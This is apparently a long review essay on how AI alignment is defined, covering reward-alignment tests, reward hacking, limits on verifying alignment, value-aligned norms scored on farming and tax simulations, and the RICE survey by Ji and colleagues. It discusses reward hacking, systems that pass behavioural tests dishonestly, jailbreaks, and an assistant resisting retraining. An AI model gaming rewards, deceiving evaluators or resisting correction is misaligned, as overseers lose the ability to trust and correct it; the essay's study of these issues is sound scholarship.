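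Two questions remain for the island: whether the robot would rather finish at the goal than cross more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than water. Any rational robot that answers both correctly is exactly aligned on the island.

The test is weaker if the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state. No finite number of such questions can prove exact alignment, because a robot choosing at random could get them all right. A robot that picks between two actions by tossing a coin will get ten questions right about once in a thousand tries. In simulated grid worlds, tests based on the robot's reward weights or its answers about its preferences produced no errors, while misaligned robots sometimes passed tests based on actions.

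The paper's most realistic experiment is a driving simulation. The tester doesn't know the human's reward function and has to build the test from the human's choices between pairs of short drives. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot with real human preferences reached 72%. Those preferences were the researchers' own, and they decided which reward functions were truly aligned by judging whether a drive each one produced looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", so there is little evidence yet that the test works with real people.

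Brown and colleagues also show how to test for alignment across all environments that have the same states and the same human reward function. The tester first rescales the rewards so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. If the human gives some state 0.6, the tester builds a world in which the robot can either stay in that state or gamble, with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst. The robot should stay. In a second world, the chance of the best state is 65%, and the robot should gamble. A robot that does both must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. The paper calls this a two-query test, but each query covers what the robot would do in every state, and the tester has to be able to build any world they like.

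### When improving a proxy makes things worse

Engineers usually don't have the human's reward function, so they train a system on a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when doing better on the proxy could mean doing worse on the real thing. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

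`J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)`

where `J₁(π)` is the total reward that π can expect under the first function and `J₂(π)` is the same under the second. In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower with the owner.

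That changes once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on this proxy and 0.5 with the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 with the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or scores them all the same. Considering only policies that are nearly the best according to the proxy doesn't help.

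They conclude that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable when judged against someone's broader values, and that people should check a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it. They also warn that their definition may be too strict, because it counts any pair of policies that the functions rank differently, however unlikely training is to find them. For example, they say an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes the same strictness but still calls the definition canonical.

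Unhackability and ε-value alignment do not guarantee each other. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that happens to clean all three rooms is still exactly aligned. A proxy that is always zero is unhackable, but a robot trained on it may do nothing.

Many researchers use "reward hacking" more loosely, for something an agent does. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses it to mean finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, such as exploiting a bug in a simulator. In this sense, the robot that cleans all three rooms hasn't hacked its reward function, even though the function is hackable.

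Other researchers measure the distance between two reward functions directly. Simply subtracting one set of scores from the other would be misleading, as the example of the robot that hated leaving the laboratory showed. A method called EPIC first removes certain differences that don't affect which policy is best, then measures how closely the remaining scores correlate. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small EPIC distance limits how differently the resulting policies can perform. A later family of measures, STARC, bounds the worst-case loss from below as well as above, so a large distance implies a large worst-case loss. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that the STARC measures that track this loss best also take much more computation. All of these measures need a true reward function for comparison, which engineers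 usually lack.

### Why there is no general test

Some proofs show that nobody can verify alignment in general, which may seem to conflict with Brown and colleagues' short tests. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that if a test has to cover an unlimited range of inputs and work for every system in a broad class, it can meet any two of these requirements but not all three: it never passes a misaligned system, it never fails an aligned one, and it finishes in a reasonable time.

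Part of the difficulty is computational. For feedforward neural networks, in which signals pass one way from input to output, the checking problem is NP-hard, so no method is fast in every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can run any program, no method can always give the right answer. Agarwal notes that today's language models have limited memory and precision, so this second result doesn't strictly apply to them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly concludes that checking a fixed, finite system is possible in principle but would take too long in the worst case.

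Testing is also difficult because a tester sees only finitely many answers. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is above some threshold. The system counts as aligned if it says yes to at least 95% of inputs, so the threshold must be 0.05 or lower. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 give different answers only to numbers between the two thresholds, so a tester who asks about 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell them apart.

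The system in this example would be easy to test for someone who knew how it worked. They could ask about 0.05, and the answer would settle every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. Similarly, Brown and colleagues can use short tests because they assume a rational robot and a reward function of a known form, so they know which questions matter. Nobody knows this much about a large language model. Großmann observes that the hardness results concern the worst case and don't show that every restricted system is hard to check.

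*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) also proves a hardness result, this one for checking that a policy is safe on every input, but draws a much stronger conclusion. It argues that safe machine learning is logically impossible because people use machine learning when they can't list all the rules, yet would need the full list to produce examples that teach those rules. This doesn't follow, because RLHF already gets such examples from people who can't state the rules.

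### One person with one fixed reward function

All these definitions assume that the human has a reward function. Brown and colleagues allow for people who can't write theirs down, but still treat it as the ground truth behind a person's choices. If a reward function can't represent people's values, as some critics argue, the loss in the formula has no definite size.

These definitions also assume that the reward function stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe θ as "static", and R in the formula for ε-value alignment has no time index, so the formula can't represent the shifting targets that Großmann describes. If the slow hospital robot gets the doctor used to waiting, it is misaligned by her old reward function and aligned by her new one. Großmann also distinguishes three problems: finding out what people want, deciding what the target should be, and coping with a target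 that moves. Reward-learning theory mainly addresses the first.

Finally, the reward function belongs to one person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. Suppose the doctor doesn't mind the robot using the corridor outside intensive care, but a patient there does and scores each trip at −500. A robot that takes this route is exactly aligned with the doctor and badly misaligned with the patient. The hospital could combine their scores, but it would have to decide how much weight to give the patient's. At 1%, the corridor is still the best route and the robot is exactly aligned. At 10%, using the corridor loses about 37 in reward, which is more than an ε of 25 allows.

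## Definitions that score rules against values

The hospital could also leave the robot's reward function alone and make a rule banning all robots from the corridor outside intensive care. The rule would apply even to a robot whose maker won't explain how the robot makes decisions. Researchers on normative multiagent systems take this approach. A multiagent system is a group of agents (people, robots or programs) that act in a shared environment, and it is normative if rules, called norms, govern their behavior. These researchers judge whether the norms are aligned, whatever goals the agents have.

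Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. Their standard example is tax. In a country without income tax, someone who has x and receives a salary ends up with x plus the salary. A 20% income tax changes the result of the same action to x plus 80% of the salary. They then ask whether the changed world tends to move towards states that a given value favours.

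### The average gain per step

Sierra and colleagues represent a value as preferences between states. Someone who values equality between men and women, for example, prefers a state in which they earn the same. `Prf^α_v(s, s′)` is the degree to which agent α prefers state s′ to state s with respect to value v. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means indifference. The degree of alignment of a norm n with v, for that agent, is

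`Algn^α_{n,v}(S, A, T) = Σ_{p∈paths} Σ_{d∈[1,length(p)]} Prf^α_v(p_I[d], p_F[d]) / Σ_{p∈paths} length(p)`

S, A and T are the world's states, actions and transitions. A path p is a sequence of transitions that can occur under the norm, and `p_I[d]` and `p_F[d]` are the states before and after its d-th transition. The numerator adds up the gains and losses in preference over every transition of every path, and the denominator counts the transitions, so the score is the average gain per transition. A positive score means alignment and a negative one misalignment.

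Suppose Ana and Ben are farmers who store all their grain. Ana starts with 20 sacks and Ben with 10, and each harvest brings Ana 30 more and Ben 10. Under a "keeping" norm, both keep what they grow. Under a "sharing" norm, whoever has the larger harvest gives a third of it to the other, so each gains 20 sacks. One of Sierra and colleagues' measures of inequality is the gap between two people's wealth divided by the richer person's wealth. The preference for a transition is the amount by which it reduces inequality.

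| | Keeping: sacks (Ana, Ben) | Inequality | Sharing: sacks (Ana, Ben) | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20, 10 | 0.5 | 20, 10 | 0.5 |
| Harvest 1 | 50, 20 | 0.6 | 40, 30 | 0.25 |
| Harvest 2 | 80, 30 | 0.625 | 60, 50 | 0.167 |
| Harvest 3 | 110, 40 | 0.636 | 80, 70 | 0.125 |
| Harvest 4 | 140, 50 | 0.643 | 100, 90 | 0.1 |

Under sharing, the four transitions gain 0.25, 0.083, 0.042 and 0.025, a total of 0.4, so the degree of alignment is 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1. Under keeping, the transitions lose 0.1, 0.025, 0.011 and 0.007, so the degree of alignment is −0.143 ÷ 4, or about −0.036. Sharing is better aligned with equality by about 0.136, a difference that Sierra and colleagues call relative alignment. Each norm has only one path here because nothing depends on chance.

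Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues sample them at random. In their own test, two players play a prisoner's dilemma ten times. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. The norms they compare are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. When one player always made the same move and the other chose at random, the graduated tax scored best on the measure of equality used above. The flat tax did no better than no tax because it reduces both players' gains by the same proportion, leaving the relative gap unchanged.

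### Several values and several people

Ana may also care about her own income. For this, Sierra and colleagues offer a measure that scores a transition by the person's gain as a share of their new wealth. Ana's average on it is 0.37 under keeping and 0.32 under sharing, so her two values favor different rules. If she weights them equally, sharing scores higher, with 0.21 against 0.16. If she puts 80% of the weight on income, keeping scores slightly higher, with 0.285 against 0.277.

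Scores can be averaged across people in the same way. Ben's income score is 0.32 under keeping and 0.39 under sharing, and the average for the two farmers is 0.34 under keeping and 0.36 under sharing. The farmers have the same total amount of grain under either norm, but sharing scores higher because the measure divides each gain by the person's own wealth, so ten sacks count for more when they go to Ben.

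With plain averages, combining scores across values first or across people first gives the same result, but with other methods the order can matter. Suppose a new norm scores 0.8 for Ana on equality and −0.2 on income, and the reverse for Ben. If the village takes each person's lower score and averages the two, the norm scores −0.2 and counts as misaligned. If it first averages the two people's scores on each value and then takes the lower average, the norm scores 0.3 and counts as aligned.

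An average over people can also rise while the worst-off person loses. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) instead draws on Rawls in a study of agents that develop their own norms. In a simulated allotment, inequality in well-being was 0.10 among the Rawlsian agents and 0.20 among ordinary ones, and the worst-off Rawlsian agent did better than the worst-off ordinary one. The paper presents this as a demonstration of the method, with the caveat that such an abstract simulation has limited application to the real world.

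### Searching for the best tax code

Sierra and colleagues score existing norms. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), Montes and Sierra instead start from a value and search for the norms that promote it most. They developed the method further in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022).

The example is a simulated society of 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade tax. Each agent starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. In each round, the program sorts the agents into five equal groups from poorest to richest and taxes each group at its own rate. The money collected grows by 5%, and each group then gets a set share of it. The authorities catch evaders with a probability of at most one half and make them pay the tax plus a fine. A tax code consists of twelve numbers: five tax rates, five shares, the chance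 of catching an evader and the size of the fine.

Montes and Sierra measure equality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The equality score is 1 minus twice the index. They take fairness to mean that evaders don't prosper, so the fairness score is twice the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group, minus 1. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

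Montes and Sierra also change the definition in two ways. They score only the state that the society reaches after ten rounds and average that score over many simulated runs, instead of averaging over transitions. The scores also come from an outside evaluator, such as a tax authority, instead of from each agent's own preferences. They consider this second change more significant because values then no longer belong to individuals.

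To find good codes they use a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It starts with 100 random tax codes and scores each one on 500 simulated runs. It then repeatedly draws two codes at random, keeps the better one, and blends the winners into new codes. The five best codes survive unchanged into the next generation. The search gave these results:

| Tax code | Equality | Fairness |
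|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Best for the two scores multiplied | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Best for the lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

An equality score of 0.95 means a Gini index of 0.025, down from 0.33 at the start. But the code with this score lets most of the evaders become the richest people in the society. The code that is best for fairness puts about 96% of them in the poorest group, mostly indirectly. It taxes the two richest groups, where uncaught evaders collect, at around 70%, and sends 42% of the fund to the middle group and only 2% to the poorest. The poorest group has forty members and there are only ten evaders, so at least thirty people who paid their taxes are in that group too, which does not affect the fairness score.

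A degree of alignment helps here because a yes-or-no definition would probably pass the last three codes in the table without giving a way to choose among them. The scores show that pursuing equality alone sacrifices fairness, while pursuing fairness alone still improves equality. The choice between the last two codes still depends on whether one would give up 0.03 of equality for 0.14 of fairness. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) extends this kind of search to five values and to agents who differ in what they value.

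Scores also make it possible to calculate how much each norm contributes to a result. Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each member of a group with the average amount it adds to the joint result, taken across every order in which the members could join. The best code for equality scores 0.61 higher than having no tax, and the tax rates account for 0.50 of that difference and the fine for 0.01.

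### Choosing norms by the values they promote

In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) start with a list of candidate norms and a table that scores how far each one promotes or demotes each value, from −1 to 1. They also need the society's ranking of those values, the cost of each norm, and a record of which norms conflict with or duplicate one another. A standard optimisation program then picks the best compatible set within a budget, without any simulation. The program can choose among 5,000 norms in a few minutes, so it could handle the 1,411 proposals that French citizens had submitted to a public law-making website by late 2017.

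The paper's example is an airport border. One norm lets everyone cross freely, which fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety. Others require passengers to register a passport or fill in a form, with the opposite effect. If the society prefers free movement, Serramia and colleagues say the best set combines free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors, but under their own formula free crossing alone scores higher. For example, if free movement is worth 2 and safety 1, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and a form scores −2 + 1 = −1, so adding a form lowers the total.

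Montes and Sierra object that the table of support is given without justification, and that only outcomes can show whether a norm promotes a value. Their tax codes give this some support. The code in the last row of the table of tax codes has an 85% fine and catches evaders 45% of the time, but it scores lower on fairness than the code above it, which has a 77% fine and catches them 31% of the time. Someone filling in a table of support would probably expect the opposite, since a heavier fine and a better chance of catching evaders seem likely to make a code fairer.

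For other norms, a simulation would add little. Serramia and colleagues mention the custom of wearing dark clothes to a funeral, which promotes respect because people understand it as respectful. It's hard to see what state of the world a program should check ten rounds later. The outcome-based method also requires someone to supply a numerical measure of fairness, while Serramia and colleagues' method requires a judgment about each norm.

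### Who sets the numbers

Sierra and colleagues offer four ways to measure a preference for "equality". One is the measure of personal income that favoured keeping for Ana. It ranks states higher when she is richer, whatever happens to Ben. Anyone who adopted it could calculate, without any error in arithmetic, that keeping is better aligned with equality than sharing. Montes and Sierra leave the meaning of each value entirely to the system's designer.

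Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, would involve more people. They consider online platforms such as Uber, and systems that coordinate a city's traffic. The owner, builders and users first agree on a list of values, such as safety. They then turn each value into things they can measure, such as the number and severity of accidents, and turn those into scoring functions with targets. The procedure is sensible, but it assumes that they can agree, and the owner still decides whether to deploy the system. Other researchers try to learn the values from data about people's preferences, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and, with reinforcement learning, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

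### What averaging does to disasters

Suppose a village norm lets farmers store all their grain in one barn, which improves food security by 0.1 a year. Once a century the barn burns down and people starve. No preference can go below −1, so the famine year counts as −1 and the average over the century is (99 × 0.1 − 1) ÷ 100 = 0.089. A norm that requires separate barns, improves food security by 0.08 every year and never leads to famine scores 0.08, which is lower than the single-barn norm. ε-value alignment also averages over chance, but it sets no limit on how bad an outcome can be.

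The formula can also give too much weight to an unlikely disaster. Sierra and colleagues weight every path equally for simplicity, and suggest using real probabilities where people know them. Without those probabilities, in a model with four equally long paths, one that ends in a fire gets a quarter of the weight, however unlikely it is.

*Measuring Value Alignment* applies a version of the formula to a self-driving car. "Always drive slow" scores 0 on safety, and "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22, because it can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one and then to an accident. The ranking is plausible, but the score of 0 assumes that slow driving always keeps the car safe, while the example puts the chance at only 90%. The paper also averages within each path before averaging across paths, whereas Sierra and colleagues pool all the transitions. Suppose one path ends in a crash at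 the first step, for a loss of 0.6, and another gains 0.1 at each of nine steps. Pooling gives 0.03, which counts as aligned, but averaging each path first gives −0.25, which counts as misaligned.

A temporary disaster can leave the score unchanged. In the farmers' table, the gains under sharing add up to the difference between the first and last inequality figures, so the score would still be 0.1 if Ben had lost everything after the second harvest and recovered by the fourth. Montes and Sierra's version has the same problem because it uses only the final state.

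### Agents that adapt, and values that change

Noriega and Plaza assume that a platform can't see how its participants make decisions. This is true of a platform where other companies' language model agents trade, so norms are an attractive way to control them. But Montes and Sierra's scores come from agents that never adapt: honest agents always pay their taxes, and evaders always try not to. The rules also apply to everyone exactly as written. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason. A score of 0.95 for a new tax code could be meaningless if a language model agent looked for loopholes in it.

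Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, say that a system of people and technology is in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values align with each other. They say this equilibrium won't last, because members come and go and their values and norms evolve. They propose to restore it by refining the norms and also by influencing the members' values. The second method raises Großmann's worry about systems that influence their own test, since a platform could improve its score just by persuading its users to want what the rules already give them.

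## The four-property definition of Ji and colleagues

Alignment research can include work as different as scoring tax codes and stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, so a survey of the whole field needs a definition that covers both. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), offers one that later papers often borrow. Most of the team worked at Peking University, and the survey later appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*.

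Ji and colleagues say that alignment aims to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values", and that it concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities. They acknowledge that no definition of alignment is universally accepted. Most definitions refer to human intentions, but "human" could mean one person or all of humanity, and Ji and colleagues use Gabriel's list of targets to show that "intentions" is no clearer. They leave these meanings open and describe the objectives of alignment as four properties: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE).

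### The four properties

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions and decide who gets a loan.

Robustness means that the assistant keeps working as intended in unusual conditions and when people try to break it. Ji and colleagues give the example of a language model that should refuse harmful requests but complies when given a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round its training. The bank's assistant would lack robustness if a customer could get it to reveal a neighbour's balance, or if it began approving everyone in a recession unlike any in its training data.

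Interpretability means that people can understand how an AI system reasons. Engineers can pursue this by training the system to be honest about its reasoning, or by building tools that examine the concepts and mechanisms inside its neural network. Interpretability is useful because a dishonest system can pass tests of its behaviour, and because a customer who is refused a loan may want to know why.

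Controllability means that people can direct the system and step in when it goes wrong. During training, this requires ways to supervise work that people can't easily judge unaided, which researchers call scalable oversight. After release, it requires corrigibility, which means the system doesn't resist when people shut it down or change its objectives. The bank should be able to suspend its assistant as soon as someone notices a mistake.

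Ethicality means that the system upholds human norms and values, including social conventions and moral rules. A system fails if it is biased against particular groups, for example by marking down loan applicants because they are immigrants. Ji and colleagues want systems to meet "global moral standards", but they also cite the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that modern society has no unified standard of value. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz surveyed people in 20 countries and identified ten values that people recognise across cultures, including security. These shared values help somewhat, but people can agree that security matters and still disagree about how much risk a bank should take on a poor applicant.

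### A cycle of training and checking

Ji and colleagues divide alignment work into two phases. Forward alignment, the training phase, covers learning from feedback, as in RLHF, and learning under distribution shift, which means keeping a system aligned when its inputs differ from those it was trained on. Backward alignment covers assurance, which means gathering evidence about whether a system is aligned, and governance, which means making and enforcing rules. Despite its name, backward alignment continues throughout a system's life, including before training.

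A set of "alignment requirements" connects the phases. These specify which forms of the four properties a system needs, in which settings, and how to measure them. The bank might start by requiring that its assistant never reveal one customer's details to another, and check this with 500 prompts in English. Engineers train the assistant until it passes. Then a red team, whose job is to attack the system, finds that it reveals the details when someone asks in Polish. The bank extends the requirement to every language its customers use, and the engineers retrain the assistant. After release, complaints show that it turns down nearly everyone who has recently moved to the country, because they have no credit history there, so the bank adds a requirement about them. The cycle repeats until the system reaches "a sufficient level of alignment", for which Ji and colleagues give no threshold.

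This arrangement partly meets Großmann's demand for a target fixed in advance, since the target stays fixed within each round of testing but can change between rounds. However, the bank could respond to a failed test by relaxing the requirement, and its assistant would then pass without having improved. The outside audits that Ji and colleagues include under governance would help if the auditors looked at the old requirements as well as the new ones.

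Ji and colleagues prefer this scheme to the split between outer and inner alignment. They report complaints that people use the terms to mean different things, and that the split adds difficulty by singling out problems nobody has to solve to succeed. The first complaint is fair, since LaCroix and Prince count as inner alignment many ordinary failures that Hubinger and colleagues left out. In the new scheme, learning from feedback roughly replaces outer alignment and learning under distribution shift roughly replaces inner alignment, but Ji and colleagues define each category by what engineers do. In learning from feedback, engineers take an input and the system's response as given and ask how to provide feedback on the response. In learning under distribution shift, they ask what happens when the inputs change.

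It can still be hard to tell which kind of work a failure calls for. In one of the survey's examples, a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless gives a detailed answer to a dangerous question. Perhaps the people rating its answers would have marked this one down, and the model failed to generalize from their feedback. Or perhaps they had been rewarding detail all along, in which case the feedback was at fault. Ji and colleagues concede that the distinction can be vague. Their scheme has a clearer advantage in including assurance and governance, since a system could have perfect outer and inner alignment without anyone having good evidence of it.

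### How much the definition takes in

In a table of two dozen methods and policies, Ji and colleagues mark which of the four properties each one serves, as a primary or a secondary objective. These are some of the rows:

| Work | Robustness | Interpretability | Controllability | Ethicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | secondary | – | primary | primary |
| Adversarial training (on inputs meant to cause failures) | primary | – | secondary | – |
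| Red teaming | primary | – | secondary | primary |
| Interpretability tools | – | primary | secondary | – |
| Tests for extreme risks | – | secondary | primary | secondary |
| Government regulation | primary | primary | primary | primary |

Industry self-regulation, third-party audits, international agreements and policy on open-source models also have all four properties as primary objectives. A civil servant who drafts a law requiring companies to report on their most advanced models is therefore doing alignment work. The survey's chapter on governance also discusses job losses, monopolies and the unequal spread of AI's benefits between countries. The bank's assistant could have all four properties and still put the loan officers out of work, so "alignment" here covers much more than a property of AI systems.

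Ji and colleagues know that their definition is broad. They call it "an explicit choice" and accept that the boundaries of alignment are open to debate. When they announced the survey on an online forum, they presented it through its four areas of research and didn't mention RICE. One reader there praised the survey as "a grab bag of things". Such breadth isn't a serious fault in a survey, whose readers want wide coverage, but a definition also has to leave things out.

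### Whether the properties are necessary or sufficient

Suppose the bank's assistant always does what the bank, its customers and its regulators want, but nobody can work out how it does so. It is aligned by the one-line definition. However, Ji and colleagues also write that an aligned system "should possess" all four characteristics, and the assistant lacks interpretability.

Ji and colleagues include interpretability mainly because good behaviour in tests may be misleading. That is a reason to want evidence of alignment, which isn't the same as alignment itself. An X-ray can show that a bone has healed, but the bone would have healed without it. Honesty is different, because people who want an honest assistant don't get what they want if it conceals its reasons. Ji and colleagues put both honesty and the readability of the network under interpretability, though an assistant could be entirely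 honest and still run on a network that nobody can read.

Controllability can also conflict with ethicality. Suppose a manager orders the assistant to reject every applicant with a foreign-sounding surname. The assistant would have to obey to be controllable but refuse to be ethical. Ji and colleagues list the properties in no particular order and give no rule for ranking them.

One way to resolve this conflict is to read controllability narrowly as corrigibility, meaning that the system doesn't resist correction. The assistant could then refuse the order and still let the manager switch it off. But corrigibility also covers changes to a system's objectives, so the assistant would keep its ethics only until the people in charge decided to change them, and the manager could have engineers retrain it until it complied. An assistant that resisted retraining would avoid this, but then the bank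 couldn't correct it if its ethics turned out to be mistaken. It probably makes sense to accept the risk that the manager will misuse retraining and to put legal limits on the manager, which is perhaps the best argument for including governance in the survey.

Robustness can also conflict with controllability. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* discusses work that makes language models less likely to invent facts. People worried about misinformation will welcome this work, but those worried about AI taking power may object unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because a more competent system with bad aims is harder to stop.

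The four properties also aren't clearly sufficient. Suppose the assistant always offers the loan with the quickest approval when customers ask for the cheapest one. It does this in every condition, explains why, stops when someone tells it to, and treats all customers alike. It seems to have all four properties, but it doesn't do what customers want. Ji and colleagues could reply that it isn't robust, because they say robustness concerns the correctness of a system's objective as well as its abilities. But the correct objective is presumably the one that people intend. Robustness, which was supposed to help explain the one-line definition, would then depend on that definition.

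Ji and colleagues have a better defence. They describe the four properties as "not end goals in themselves but intermediate objectives in service of alignment". A means can be useful without being necessary or sufficient. On this view, the unreadable assistant could be aligned, although the bank would be taking a risk by relying on it, and the assistant that offers quick loans would be misaligned.

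This defence fits three of the properties well. Interpretability provides evidence, controllability lets people repair mistakes, and robustness keeps behaviour good in new conditions. It doesn't fit ethicality, because behaving in line with human values is already half of the one-line definition. The alignment cycle also makes the defence harder to sustain, because engineers train and test against requirements stated in terms of the four properties, so in practice those properties are the standard. Someone would still need to ask customers whether they were getting the loans they wanted.

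### Misuse and the edge of alignment

Ji and colleagues treat alignment as a large part of AI safety, but not all of it, and they treat malicious use as a borderline case. If a terrorist asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous pathogen and it explains, this "might not be considered a failure of alignment", because the chatbot is doing what its user intends. Yet under robustness they say that an aligned model should refuse harmful requests, and under ethicality they rule out harm to individuals. Elsewhere they write that aligning a system with human intent may not be enough.

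They reconcile these statements by saying that such a chatbot is aligned with a person who has bad intentions but not with universally held values. That is consistent, and the swindler's assistant can be described the same way. But a system with all four properties would have refused to help the terrorist, so the chatbot did fail by the RICE standard. The boundary makes more sense for misuse that a system couldn't have recognised. For example, a blackmailer might ask a video program for an ordinary-looking clip of a man entering a hotel, and nothing in the request would reveal its purpose.

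Competition between developers is the other main boundary case. A careful company may fear that rivals will overtake it if it spends longer on safety, so every company spends less time on it than it would like. Ji and colleagues regard this as a reason developers neglect alignment, rather than as misalignment itself. But the usual remedy is national or international policy, which their table counts as alignment work. Open-source models raise the same difficulty. The main argument against publishing a powerful model is that people may misuse it or retrain it to do harm. That problem is on the boundary of alignment, yet policy on open-source models supposedly serves all four of alignment's objectives.

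### Comparison with FATE

FATE, which stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, is a set of principles that researchers on the social effects of AI often use. Ji and colleagues say it describes high-level qualities that AI systems should have if people are to live alongside them. They present RICE as an answer to the more practical question of what the people who design and govern AI systems must do to keep them aligned.

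The lists partly overlap. Transparency is close to interpretability, and fairness and ethics both fall under ethicality. FATE has no direct counterpart to robustness or controllability, and RICE has none to accountability. If the bank's assistant wrongly refuses someone a loan, controllability lets the bank correct the assistant, but the bank could still ignore the applicant's complaint. Accountability means that the bank has to answer to the applicant.

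History probably explains part of the difference. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces safety research to philosophers who worried about threats to humanity's existence and wanted robust human oversight. Someone who starts from that worry will think first about whether people can stop the machine. Ji and colleagues do cover accountability through audits and regulation, but they treat these as ways to achieve the four properties. An applicant might still want an explanation and an appeal from a bank whose assistant scored well on all four.

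### Definition or checklist

Later authors mostly use RICE as a checklist. Jonker and Gomstyn (2024), in *What is AI alignment?*, an explainer for the technology company IBM, define alignment as building people's values and goals into AI models so that the models are useful, safe and dependable. They introduce RICE after this definition, as four key principles. They also extend ethicality to include environmental sustainability, which Ji and colleagues don't mention when they explain the term.

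Khamassi and colleagues treat the four RICE properties as objectives that a theory of alignment should help to achieve. They argue that strong alignment, in which a system understands human values and the effects of its actions, could contribute to all four. Being able to predict an action's effects helps a system judge whether the action is desirable, and may also help it cope with unfamiliar situations. Their own definition of alignment doesn't depend on the four properties.

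*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to treating RICE as a definition, because it calls the four properties "essential criteria", a stronger term than "intermediate objectives". But it presents RICE alongside other schemes, including the split between outer and inner alignment.

Surveys can also define alignment much more narrowly. Chua, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, sort safety concerns into five categories, only one of which is alignment. They put lack of explainability under the safety of the model, jailbreaks under the safety of prompts, and scalable oversight under "safety at scale". The alignment category mostly covers ethics, moral values and the methods for training models to follow them, so much of what RICE includes appears elsewhere in their survey.

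## How surveys of language model training define alignment

Most surveys of language model training define alignment in a sentence and then spend dozens of pages on methods. The definition is usually vague, so in practice the methods determine what counts as aligned. Language researchers once used the word to mean matching the words of a Chinese sentence to those of its English translation, as Xiao and Zhu (2025) recall in *Natural Language Processing*. Surveys of alignment in the newer sense began to appear in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

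### Four early surveys

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, define alignment as a match between human values and both the outer objective that designers specify and the inner objective that the system actually optimises. They add interpretability as a third topic, and complain that other reviews cover little besides outer alignment. They admit that their definition is imprecise because it doesn't say what human values are. They also reject Christiano's definition as too general, because almost all AI models, they argue, try to do what their creators want. This objection seems mistaken, since a system with the wrong inner objective is not trying to do what its creators want.

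In their discussion of methods, Shen and colleagues first narrow human values to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. RLHF then uses people's preferences between answers as a proxy for those values, and a reward model's predictions as a proxy for the preferences. Each step makes the target of alignment easier to train on, but may lose part of what people wanted.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) names "human expectations" as the target of alignment and covers data collection, training and evaluation in the order an engineer would do them. Much of the data it describes comes from other models. In one method, ChatGPT and a weaker "student" model answer the same instructions, a language model compares the answers, and researchers keep only the instructions on which the student did worse. The student then learns to answer more like ChatGPT, whose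 answers may or may not meet human expectations.

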